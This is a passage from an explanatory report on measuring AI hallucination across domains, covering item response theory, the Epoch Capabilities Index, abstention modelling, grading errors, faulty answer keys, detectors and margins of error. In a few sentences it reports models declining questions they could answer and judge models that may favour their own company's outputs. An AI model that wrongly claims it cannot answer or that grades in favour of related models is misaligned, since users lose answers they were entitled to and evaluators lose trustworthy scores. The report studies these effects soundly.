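
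### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has a capability in place of an ability, and the formula predicts its score on a benchmark rather than its chance of answering one question correctly. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

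Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

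| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In a plain average, ARC-AGI would have more than twice as much influence on comparisons in this range. The index counts both gains as the same ten-point improvement in capability.

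The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some results were clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

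They also point out that the result depends on how benchmarks are divided, because the index uses benchmark averages. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The index therefore still has the weighting problem that affects plain averages.

### Modelling abstentions in two steps

Li and Hofmann and their colleagues record each answer only as correct or not, so their ability estimates don't penalise hallucination any more than accuracy does. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers also has to account for abstentions. One approach is to estimate first whether the model attempts a question, then whether its answer is right:

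P(correct) = P(attempts) × P(right if it attempts)

P(wrong) = P(attempts) × P(wrong if it attempts)

*Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026) describes this method for school tests. Each step has its own version of the two-parameter formula, with the test-taker's willingness to answer used in the first and their ability in the second. An evaluator could use the results to predict a net score. If a model has a 60% chance of attempting each question and an 80% chance of being right when it does, it will average 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its net score would be 36.

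Simpler treatments can badly distort the estimated ability. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a model would get 50 right if it answered them all. It answers only the 40 it is most confident about and gets 32 right.

| Treatment of the 60 abstentions | Correct answers | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer them | 50 of 100 | 0 |
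| Count them as errors | 32 of 100 | −0.75 |
| Drop them | 32 of 40 | 1.39 |

Counting abstentions as errors, as plain accuracy does, understates the model's knowledge, while dropping them overstates it because the model chose to answer the questions it was likely to get right. Removing every test-taker who skipped a question is worse. In Özdemir's simulations, students had a 15% chance of skipping each of 20 questions, so only about 4% would answer them all. When weaker students skipped more often, those who remained were 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations above average ability. Removing every language model that abstained would mostly leave the ones that always guess.

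The two-step method doesn't fully solve the problem either. It assumes that, for a given model and question, whether the model answers is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. A model that abstains when it would be wrong, as it should, violates this assumption. The second step then measures the model's accuracy on the questions it answers rather than its knowledge. To measure knowledge, an evaluator still needs to instruct the model to answer every question, as Epoch AI does on SimpleQA Verified.

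*A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) reverses the order. It assumes that a student skips a question only after failing to find the answer, and that a general tendency to skip determines whether the student guesses instead. This seems closer to how a language model ought to behave, but *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports cases in which a model could answer a question but said that it couldn't.

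No published study seems to have applied a two-step model to language models' answers to factual questions. The closest example concerns political opinions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) collected 105 responses from each of six models to each of 105 prompts about economic and social issues. They estimated first whether a model would decline to take a position, then which way it leaned when it took one. They concluded that ordinary models often avoid taking a position rather than show a bias. However, their method uses one underlying score for both steps, which wouldn't work for factual questions because a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess when it should decline.

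A factual version would also need many models. In Özdemir's simulations, the two-step method produced a usable solution in at most 5% of runs with 40 test-takers and at least 97% with 200. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models when they launched AA-Omniscience, and several came from the same developers, so they were probably less varied than 36 students. Willingness to answer may also need a separate estimate in each domain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the relationship between how well models abstain and how often they answer correctly varies between datasets.

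### Hard questions or little knowledge

Item response theory has a more basic limitation for comparing domains. Its formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so hard questions and a lack of knowledge can produce the same scores. Suppose three models take a law test and a medicine test, and every question has a discrimination of 1.

| | Law score | Medicine score | Abilities if law questions are harder | Abilities if both tests are equally hard |
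|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 12% | 50% | Law 0, medicine 0 | Law −2, medicine 0 |
| Model T | 27% | 73% | Law 1, medicine 1 | Law −1, medicine 1 |
| Model U | 50% | 88% | Law 2, medicine 2 | Law 0, medicine 2 |

Two explanations predict exactly the same scores. In one, the law questions have a difficulty of 2, the medicine questions have a difficulty of 0, and each model is equally able in both subjects. In the other, all the questions have a difficulty of 0 and each model is two units worse at law. Testing more models or adding similar questions can't show which explanation is right, which statisticians call an identification problem.

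A method that gives each model a single ability must rate the law questions as harder. But that result comes from assuming that each model is equally good at both subjects, not from the data.

Ho and colleagues face a milder version of the problem. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves their predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande at zero. This choice is harmless because all their models and benchmarks share one scale. If models have a separate ability in each domain, each domain also needs its own zero and unit. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the formulas separately to each of six domains in each of seven languages. An ability of 1 in one of those 42 fits doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of knowledge as an ability of 1 in another.

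Epoch AI's indexes for mathematics and software engineering have the same limitation. They take each benchmark's difficulty from the general index, then estimate a model's capability from its scores in one domain. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. It also warns against using the indexes to compare long-term progress between domains, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

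Comparisons between models are still valid. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models did better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than expected from their general scores. A company could use such a result to choose a model for programming, but not to decide whether any model is good enough at mathematics.

### Experts and common sampling rules

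Evaluators need information from outside the models' scores to separate difficulty from knowledge. One option is to give the same questions to human experts. If lawyers get 80% on the law test, doctors get 80% on the medicine test, and Model T gets 27% and 73%, then T is 53 points behind the lawyers and 7 points behind the doctors. This method still assumes that the two groups are equally expert, but readers often want to compare a model with working professionals anyway.

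*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts, to a version of Epoch AI's method. It replaces the single capability with four, including scientific knowledge and the ability to solve abstract puzzles. Leading models ranked above every human level in scientific knowledge but below experts on the puzzles, a difference that a single index could not have shown.

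However, the results were unstable. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs gave a different solution that fitted the scores equally well. The leading models were probably better than average people at puzzles in the main solution but worse in the alternative. Human scores can therefore help to identify difficulty only if enough people take the same tests as the models.

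The other option is to choose questions from every domain by the same rule. For example, an evaluator could pick facts at random from the standard textbooks for newly qualified lawyers and doctors, and turn each one into a question. A score of 40% in law and 60% in medicine would then mean that the model knows a smaller share of the facts in the law textbooks than in the medical ones. The law textbooks might still contain more obscure facts, but readers would know what the percentages refer to.

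### Questions chosen because models fail them

Many benchmark designers do nearly the opposite and keep questions because current models get them wrong. This keeps a benchmark useful for comparing strong models, but it can erase real differences between domains. Suppose designers write 1,000 questions in each of two domains and discard those that a reference model answers correctly. They then test a new model that correctly answers every question the reference model did, plus a quarter of the rest in each domain.

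| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discarded because the reference model got them right | 400 | 800 |
| Kept | 600 | 200 |
| New model's score on all the questions | 55% | 85% |
| New model's score on the questions kept | 25% | 25% |

The new model is 30 points better in medicine on the original questions, but the final benchmark shows no difference. The filter also gives the reference model a score of zero in both domains, so it is unfair to that model and probably to others with similar knowledge.

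Designers could recover much of the lost information by publishing the share of questions they discarded in each domain. In this example, readers could see from the discard rates of 40% and 80% that models knew far more of the medicine questions. Jackson and colleagues also used models' results to make AA-Omniscience hard enough, and its low scores in a domain partly reflect that choice. No published study seems to have measured how much this kind of filtering changes comparisons between domains.

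Filtering also makes difficulty harder to estimate. If no model answers a question correctly, its difficulty could be just above the best model's ability or far above it. Hofmann and colleagues note that their method gives all such questions practically the same maximum difficulty, so it gives no good basis for choosing among them when testing a stronger model. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them.

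### The case for separate domain scores

Domains can differ in what counts as a good answer as well as in difficulty. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that experts in each field should help design its benchmark from the start. They compared answers from experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to 64 questions about elections and medicine. An automatic checker gave each answer 12 scores, including an overall hallucination score.

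In politics, the expert had a better overall score than the model. In medicine, the checker rated the physician's answers as more likely to be hallucinated than the model's. The physician made many factual claims without citing evidence, which the checker treated as a sign of hallucination, while the model often referred to recognised medical knowledge. The physician explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients, and he gave medical school as his source when the researchers pressed him for one.

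This small study used one physician and one model, and it is mainly evidence against that checker. A better checker might work in both fields, but it wouldn't remove another difference the study found. The law sets a single answer to who can register to vote in Arizona, so a confident answer can be right. But a patient's symptoms may fit several diagnoses until test results arrive, and confidently naming one before then can be a hallucination.

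If experts in each field set their own standards, an average across domains would combine marks that mean different things, though Norman and colleagues don't directly argue against combining domain scores. Separate scores also let readers ignore the domains they don't need. Experts can charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that developers can share the questions and reuse them with later models.

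The main drawback of separate scores is that they often don't produce an overall ranking. In the earlier example, Model Y was better at law and Model X at medicine. A law firm should choose Y and a clinic X, but a hospital that wants one model for both its lawyers and doctors still has to decide how much each domain matters. A website could let readers set these weights themselves, which seems better than using the same weights for everyone.

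Domain scores are also noisier than an overall score because each uses fewer questions. AA-Omniscience originally had 600 public questions, an average of 100 for each of its six domains and 14 for each of its 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues say this set gives a good indication of a model's overall performance but is too small for reliable results by domain or topic. The full version 1.1 has about 71 questions per topic. Evaluators can merge small topics to reduce the noise, but a broader category may again hide differences within it.

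## Errors in grading and in the answer key, and the margin of error

A penalty for wrong answers increases the effect of every grading mistake. If a grader marks a right answer wrong, plain accuracy falls by the credit for one question. A net score with a penalty of 1 falls by twice as much, because the model loses a point it earned and also receives a penalty it shouldn't. With a penalty of 9, the score falls by ten times as much. Someone who prefers plain accuracy can therefore argue that penalised scores need better graders than evaluators have. The strength of that argument depends on how often graders and answer keys are wrong, and on whether those errors are large compared with the chance variation from which questions are on the test.

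### What a grading mistake costs

Let *c* and *w* be the true shares of correct and wrong answers, and suppose the grader swaps right and wrong on a share *e* of them. It then records

correct = *c*(1 − *e*) + *we*

wrong = *w*(1 − *e*) + *ce*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured net score = (*c* − *w*)(1 − 2*e*)

Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79% of AA-Omniscience questions right and 12% wrong. If those are its true shares, a grader that misgrades 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would record 77% right and 14% wrong. The net score, right minus wrong, would fall from 67 to 63, and about a sixth of the answers marked wrong would actually be right.

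Stronger models lose more points to grading errors, because the loss is proportional to the net score. With the same grader, Claude 4.1 Opus's score of 4.8 in 2025 would have fallen only to 4.5, and fewer than 4% of its answers marked wrong would have been right. A negative score would rise. Grading errors therefore move scores towards zero and make progress look slower than it is.

With a penalty of *L*, the loss is (1 + *L*) × *e* × (*c* − *w*). The table shows this loss for Fable 5.2's answers.

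| Penalty | True score | Score if the grader swaps 3% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 79 | 77 | 2 |
| 1 | 67 | 63 | 4 |
| 3 | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| 9 | −29 | −49 | 20 |

Grading errors also change when a model should answer. If a grader marks 3% of right answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers right, and the intended confidence threshold is 90%, a model gains by answering only when it is at least 92.6% sure. At thresholds above 97% (penalties above about 32 points), even an answer that is certainly right loses points on average. The grader's accuracy therefore limits how large a penalty an evaluator can sensibly set.

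Real graders are unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often. For a strong model, marking right answers wrong affects the score far more than marking wrong answers right, because the model has more right answers. Rejecting 1% of Fable 5.2's right answers lowers its net score by 1.6 points, while accepting 1% of its wrong answers raises the score by only 0.2 points.

### Three graders for AA-Omniscience

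Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the first grader because its marks matched manual human grading better than those of GPT-5 and two open models. They don't report how often its marks matched the human ones, so readers can't calculate *e*. After Google retired Gemini 2.5 Flash, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said it selected Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement. According to its methodology, it based this choice on two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. The grader only decides whether an answer matches the reference on those tests, but it must also separate wrong answers from partial ones and abstentions on AA-Omniscience, so the validation is weaker evidence of its accuracy there.

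The August change moved most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. These figures also include the effects of new graders for two other tests and an update to a fourth. Small changes in the index don't rule out larger changes in the net score, because AA-Omniscience supplied only 12 of the index's 100 points at the time. If a model had 65 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per 100, and the new grader changed three from wrong to correct, its net score would rise by 6 points but its index score by only 0.4. Just 1.5 such changes per 100 questions would account for the rise in Claude Fable 5's net score from 40 in June to 43 in September.

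A better grading model can't remove every error, because the grading instructions may be inconsistent. The 2025 instructions for AA-Omniscience require numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, yet one of their examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. They also count 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million, so two careful people could follow the instructions and give different marks.

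Model graders can also disagree with people on the total number of hallucinations, as GPT-5.4 did in the test by Valjakka and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7's total was close to the human count, but it may still have marked individual answers wrongly, because false alarms and missed errors can cancel out.

Error rates may also differ between domains. The automatic checker that Norman and colleagues tested treated a physician's lack of citations as a sign of hallucination, although doctors don't normally cite sources when they talk to patients. If a grader swaps right and wrong on 1% of answers in history and 6% in law, a true net score of 60 in both domains becomes 59 in history and 53 in law. An evaluator comparing domains should therefore publish the grader's agreement with experts in each one.

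### The judges in Harvey's legal benchmark

Artificial Analysis grades its version of Harvey's legal benchmark with three judge models from different companies, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. It checked whether the judges favoured models from their own companies and found minimal bias, but doesn't give its size. It averages the three judges' scores to reduce the remaining bias.

Requiring a model to pass every criterion magnifies small grading errors, and averaging doesn't fix this. The median task has 55 criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a perfect memo only 58% of the time. Averaging the results of three such judges still gives 58%. Letting the majority decide each criterion would raise the figure to about 98%, or less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Artificial Analysis already uses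 a three-judge majority in a test of reasoning over medical records, so it could do the same here.

The hallucination check is a bigger concern. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol for this check after comparing several checkers, but the self-preference result it published covers only the panel that marks the criteria. Of the 15 highest-ranked entries, the eight from OpenAI each average at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and the seven from other companies each average at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may be that much more faithful to documents, but GPT-6 Sol might also overlook the kinds of error that it and related models make. Repeating the check with another company's model would help show which explanation is right.

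### Correcting a grader with a hand-marked sample

An evaluator can correct a model's score for a grader's bias without re-marking the whole test. An expert re-marks a random sample of the answers. The evaluator then subtracts the grader's average mark on that sample from the expert's and adds the difference to the model's score.

Suppose a grader gives Fable 5.2 a net score of 63 on 3,000 questions. An expert re-marks 300 answers and finds 7 right ones that the grader marked wrong, and 1 wrong one that it marked right. Each mistake changes the sample's total by two points, so

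correction = (7 × 2 − 1 × 2) / 300 = 0.04

This correction adds 4 points and brings the score back to 67. The standard error of the corrected score, meaning the typical size of an error due to chance, is about 2.2 points. Using the 300 expert marks alone would give a standard error of 3.9, so including the biased grader's marks still makes the estimate more precise.

The evaluator should repeat this for each model, because a grader may misgrade long answers more often or favour its own company's models. If every model has the same error rate, which needs checking, a single sample is enough, and the evaluator can divide each net score by 1 − 2*e*.

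Experts can save time by concentrating on the answers that the grader marked wrong. Fable 5.2 would have about 420 of these, about 71 of which would be right. Giving credit for those 71 would raise the score from 63 to 67.7. This is slightly too high, because about 11 wrong answers would still be marked correct, so experts should also check a sample of the answers marked correct.

Haas and colleagues used a less laborious way to find doubtful marks on SimpleQA questions. They ran the grader ten times on each response, at a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose marks varied most. Some gave a roughly correct number, or added information to a correct answer. For others, the marks varied on whether the model had attempted the question, for example because its response was that the information didn't exist. Confusing a wrong answer with an abstention doesn't affect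 accuracy, but it changes a net score. This method can't find mistakes that the grader makes consistently.

### Faulty reference answers in SimpleQA

Even a perfect grader will mark a right answer wrong if the reference answer is false. It will mark a wrong answer right less often, because the wrong answer has to match the false reference. If 3% of the reference answers are false, Fable 5.2 loses about 4.7 points at a penalty of 1, and a model that answers every question correctly scores 94.

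SimpleQA Verified gives some evidence of how much such errors matter. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step in its construction, which reduced the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. The score on the original set was 55.1.

| Step | Questions removed | F-score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove questions that share a source | 1,231 | 54.3 |
| Remove very similar questions | 431 | 54.4 |
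| Respect websites' limits on use by AI companies | 809 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 145 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 0 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 55.6 |

Most of the removed questions were not faulty. Haas and colleagues removed 145 for ambiguity or conflicting sources, 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, and corrected some other answers without removing the questions. But 12% probably overstates the problem in the original SimpleQA, because they had preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and a false reference answer causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

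Choosing questions that models fail generally raises the share with false reference answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are false, and a model correctly answers 582 (60%) of the other 970 questions. If designers discard those 582, 418 questions remain, and the share with false reference answers rises from 3% to 7%. Artificial Analysis corrected some questions in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which should have offset some of this effect, but it doesn't say how many.

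Removing or correcting faulty items raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4. The final step made the test harder, which lowered the score by 2.8 points, to 55.6. Someone who compared only that score with the first one, 55.1, might wrongly conclude that the errors in SimpleQA had hardly mattered.

The acceptable ranges account for 1.9 of the 4.4 points. For example, SimpleQA asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and the original grader rejected 8,333. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Such ranges avoid penalising answers when sources differ slightly, but they can also reward guesses. When asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a model can now give any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157, which seems too generous for a test of hallucination.

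Among the models whose scores changed, GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4, while o4-mini rose by 2.9. The falls are at least partly to be expected, because the failures of three models, including GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model, determined which questions were kept.

### Detectors that need no answer key

Because reliable answer keys are expensive, researchers have developed hallucination detectors that do not need one. Some measure patterns in a model's internal activity, and others compare the model's answers to the same question over several attempts. If a detector worked equally well in every domain, evaluators could use it where no answer key exists.

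The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three hallucination detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Two of them, hidden score and matrix entropy, measure how spread out the model's internal representations of a text are. The third, attention score, measures how much weight each piece of the text gives to itself. The model had to give the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appeared in a list. The table gives each detector's AUROC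 for the largest errors.

| Detector | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The low figures in the last column are partly due to the detectors' weakness on counting, which was there before pooling. Pooling lowers the figures further because typical scores vary more between domains than between right and wrong answers. Suppose a detector gives correct answers 10 and wrong answers 12 in multiplication, and correct answers 20 and wrong answers 22 in history. It separates right from wrong perfectly within each domain. But when the domains are pooled, wrong multiplication answers score below correct history answers, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75 if all four groups of answers are the same size.

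To fix this, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with six copies in which they had changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score, then divided by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. On small errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96. The result is promising but narrow, because they wrote the responses from a template instead of letting the model produce them, and every answer was a number. If a wrong answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the copies contains the right answer, which probably makes the error easier to spot. It's much less clear how to make suitable copies of a claim about contract law.

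Domains can also differ in their base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinations. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors in three domains, on 200 answers per domain from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models hallucinated on 2.5% of the common-sense answers, 74% of the general-knowledge answers and 93% of the answers to TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions.

The proportion of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. In a domain where 93% of answers are hallucinations, about 99% of the answers it flags are hallucinations, compared with only 17% in a domain where the base rate is 2.5%. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because it would be the same in both domains if the scores of right and wrong answers were distributed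 in the same way.

Cherif also set the detectors' thresholds in one domain and tested them in another, using the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations and the share of hallucinations that the detector flagged. Thresholds from either of the two domains with high base rates scored 0.82 on general knowledge and 0.85 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.06 on common sense. Flagging every answer would score even higher on the first two, at 0.85 on general knowledge and 0.96 on TruthfulQA.

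The best detector in *HalluScan* has a model rate its own answer, and its pooled AUROC was 0.69. Three of the six detectors gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones, and Cherif reversed their scores before comparing them. The common-sense domain contained five hallucinations, so its results are very uncertain. Larger models might do better, but detectors like these can't yet replace an answer key in a benchmark that compares domains.

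### The margin of error of a net score

Even with perfect grading, a model's score depends on which questions happen to be on the test. At a penalty of 1, each question contributes 1, 0 or −1. The average contribution is *c* − *w* and the average of its square is *c* + *w*, so on *n* unrelated questions

standard error = √((*c* + *w* − (*c* − *w*)²) / *n*)

For Fable 5.2, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.91 − 0.67², or 0.46. The table shows the result for three test sizes, with the margin that should contain the true score about 95% of the time.

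| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (all of version 1.1) | 1.2 points | ±2.4 |
| 500 (average for a domain) | 3.0 points | ±6 |
| 71 (average for a topic) | 8.1 points | ±16 |

If Fable 5.2 scored 70 in health and 64 in law, with 500 questions in each, the gap could easily be due to chance. On the full test, a 3% grading error lowers the model's score by 4 points, more than three times the standard error. Chance affects the score on a single topic more than grading errors do.

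Higher penalties increase the standard error as well as the effect of grading mistakes on the score. On the same 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points for accuracy, 2.4 for a net score with a penalty of 3, and 5.9 with a penalty of 9. An evaluator who raises the penalty should therefore add questions.

The formula for the margin of error assumes that the questions are unrelated. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that knows one of these dates has probably seen a source that gives others. If the results on any two of these questions have a correlation of 0.3, all 119 together provide only about as much information as three unrelated questions. Removing near-duplicates makes a test shorter without making it much less precise.

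Benchmarks made of long tasks are usually much smaller. Harvey's legal benchmark has 120 tasks, so Astra for Law's score of 20.8% has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 15.0% has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. If the two results were independent, the gap of 5.8 points would be about 1.2 times its standard error. Each area of legal practice has five tasks, which is far too few to show which model is best in that area.

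### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Running the same test repeatedly measures how much a model's answers vary on a fixed set of questions. Wei and colleagues expected this variation to be fairly low on SimpleQA because it has so many questions. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times for a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005. They don't give the scale, but it is almost certainly −1 to 1, because on a scale from −100 to 100, changing just one of the 6,000 answers from an abstention to a correct one moves the score by 0.017 points. A standard deviation of 0.005 on the smaller scale equals half a point on the larger one.

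Such a small variation between runs justifies running the test once, but it isn't the margin of error for the model's knowledge of a subject. A model could give identical answers in ten runs and still score several points differently on a different set of 3,000 questions. Repeated runs also can't reveal false reference answers, because the same false answers count against the model every time.

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. This removes much of the chance variation in the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard question tends to lower both. Suppose two versions of a model score 67 and 65 on 3,000 questions. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a 2-point lead could well be due to chance.

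Now suppose the marks differ on only 255 questions:

| Difference on a question | Stronger version ahead | Weaker version ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (one right, one wrong) | 60 | 45 |
| 1 point (one version abstained) | 90 | 60 |

The stronger version gains 210 points from these questions and the weaker one 150, which gives the same lead of 2 points per 100 questions. But the standard error of that lead, calculated from the differences on individual questions, is only 0.8 points. The lead is therefore 2.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

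Paired comparison also cancels the effect of some errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and both models give the same right answer, both lose the same number of points. The error still matters if one model answers correctly and the other abstains, because the abstaining model then scores higher on that question.

Readers can't make paired comparisons from the overall scores that leaderboards publish. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret could still release each model's mark on every question, identifying the questions only by number. Anyone could then calculate the margin of error for the difference between any two models.

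## Whether a penalised score predicts reliability in use

Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 on AA-Omniscience has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, but that margin applies only to similar questions asked in the same way. Many people ask chatbots easier questions and let them search the web. Few include an instruction, as AA-Omniscience does, that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Even a precise score might therefore measure how well a model follows that instruction, or how cautious it is about obscure facts, rather than how often it misleads its users.

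### Construct validity and the review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same quality, agree less with measures of different qualities, and predict what happens outside the test.

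In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used keywords to find 2,189 that might present a language model benchmark. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 for review. For each article, an expert recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its authors claimed.

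| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares itself with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| Makes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts. Hallucination is surely contested too, since evaluators disagree about whether it includes unsupported claims that are true.

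The review's own measurements were imperfect. When two experts assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, so it doesn't cover AA-Omniscience. It shows that weak evidence of validity is common, but it doesn't show that any particular penalised score is invalid.

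Bean and colleagues recommend controlling for skills that a benchmark isn't meant to measure. For a penalised score, one such skill is following the instruction about when to abstain.

### Rewording the instruction

A model's rank should not depend on how the evaluator words that instruction, but it did in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues. At a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above GPT-5, and GPT-5 above Grok 4, when the prompt gave no scoring rule. The order of these three reversed when the prompt stated the rule. The gap between Opus and Grok 4 was more than twice its standard error under both prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain their reversal. Gemini 3 Pro led by at least 24 points under both prompts, so a large lead can survive a change that reorders the models behind it.

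An answer suggested earlier in a conversation can also change how often models abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested this in models that answer from search results. When the search results were neutral and the suggestion came from a confident assistant, Google's Gemma abstained 32 percentage points less often than with no suggestion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7 points less often. When the suggestion came from an insistent user, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often and Gemma's abstention rate hardly changed. Some of gpt-oss's increase may come from the method, because the insistent user asked for confirmation and the researchers counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention.

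Just offering the option to abstain can change a model's score. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. The three models tested chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" made little difference on most ordinary multiple-choice questions.

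When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. Abstaining on them was therefore a mistake at a penalty of 1, where answering would have gained 0.32 points per question, but not at a penalty of 3, where it would have lost 0.36. The effect of "Cerulean" is still hard to explain if a model's abstention rate reflects only what it knows.

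A model that is careful about obscure facts may also not be careful in other work, such as diagnosis. The models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more when the penalty rose. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found little abstention when they told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions and GPQA. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even at a penalty of 100, and answered more than 10% wrongly. At that penalty, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score −910, while a model that never answered would score 0.

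*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models tend to keep answering at high penalties. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain hardly changed their behaviour. As in Moon's experiment, the models did better when the researchers decided which answers to keep, this time by applying the rule to the models' stated confidence.

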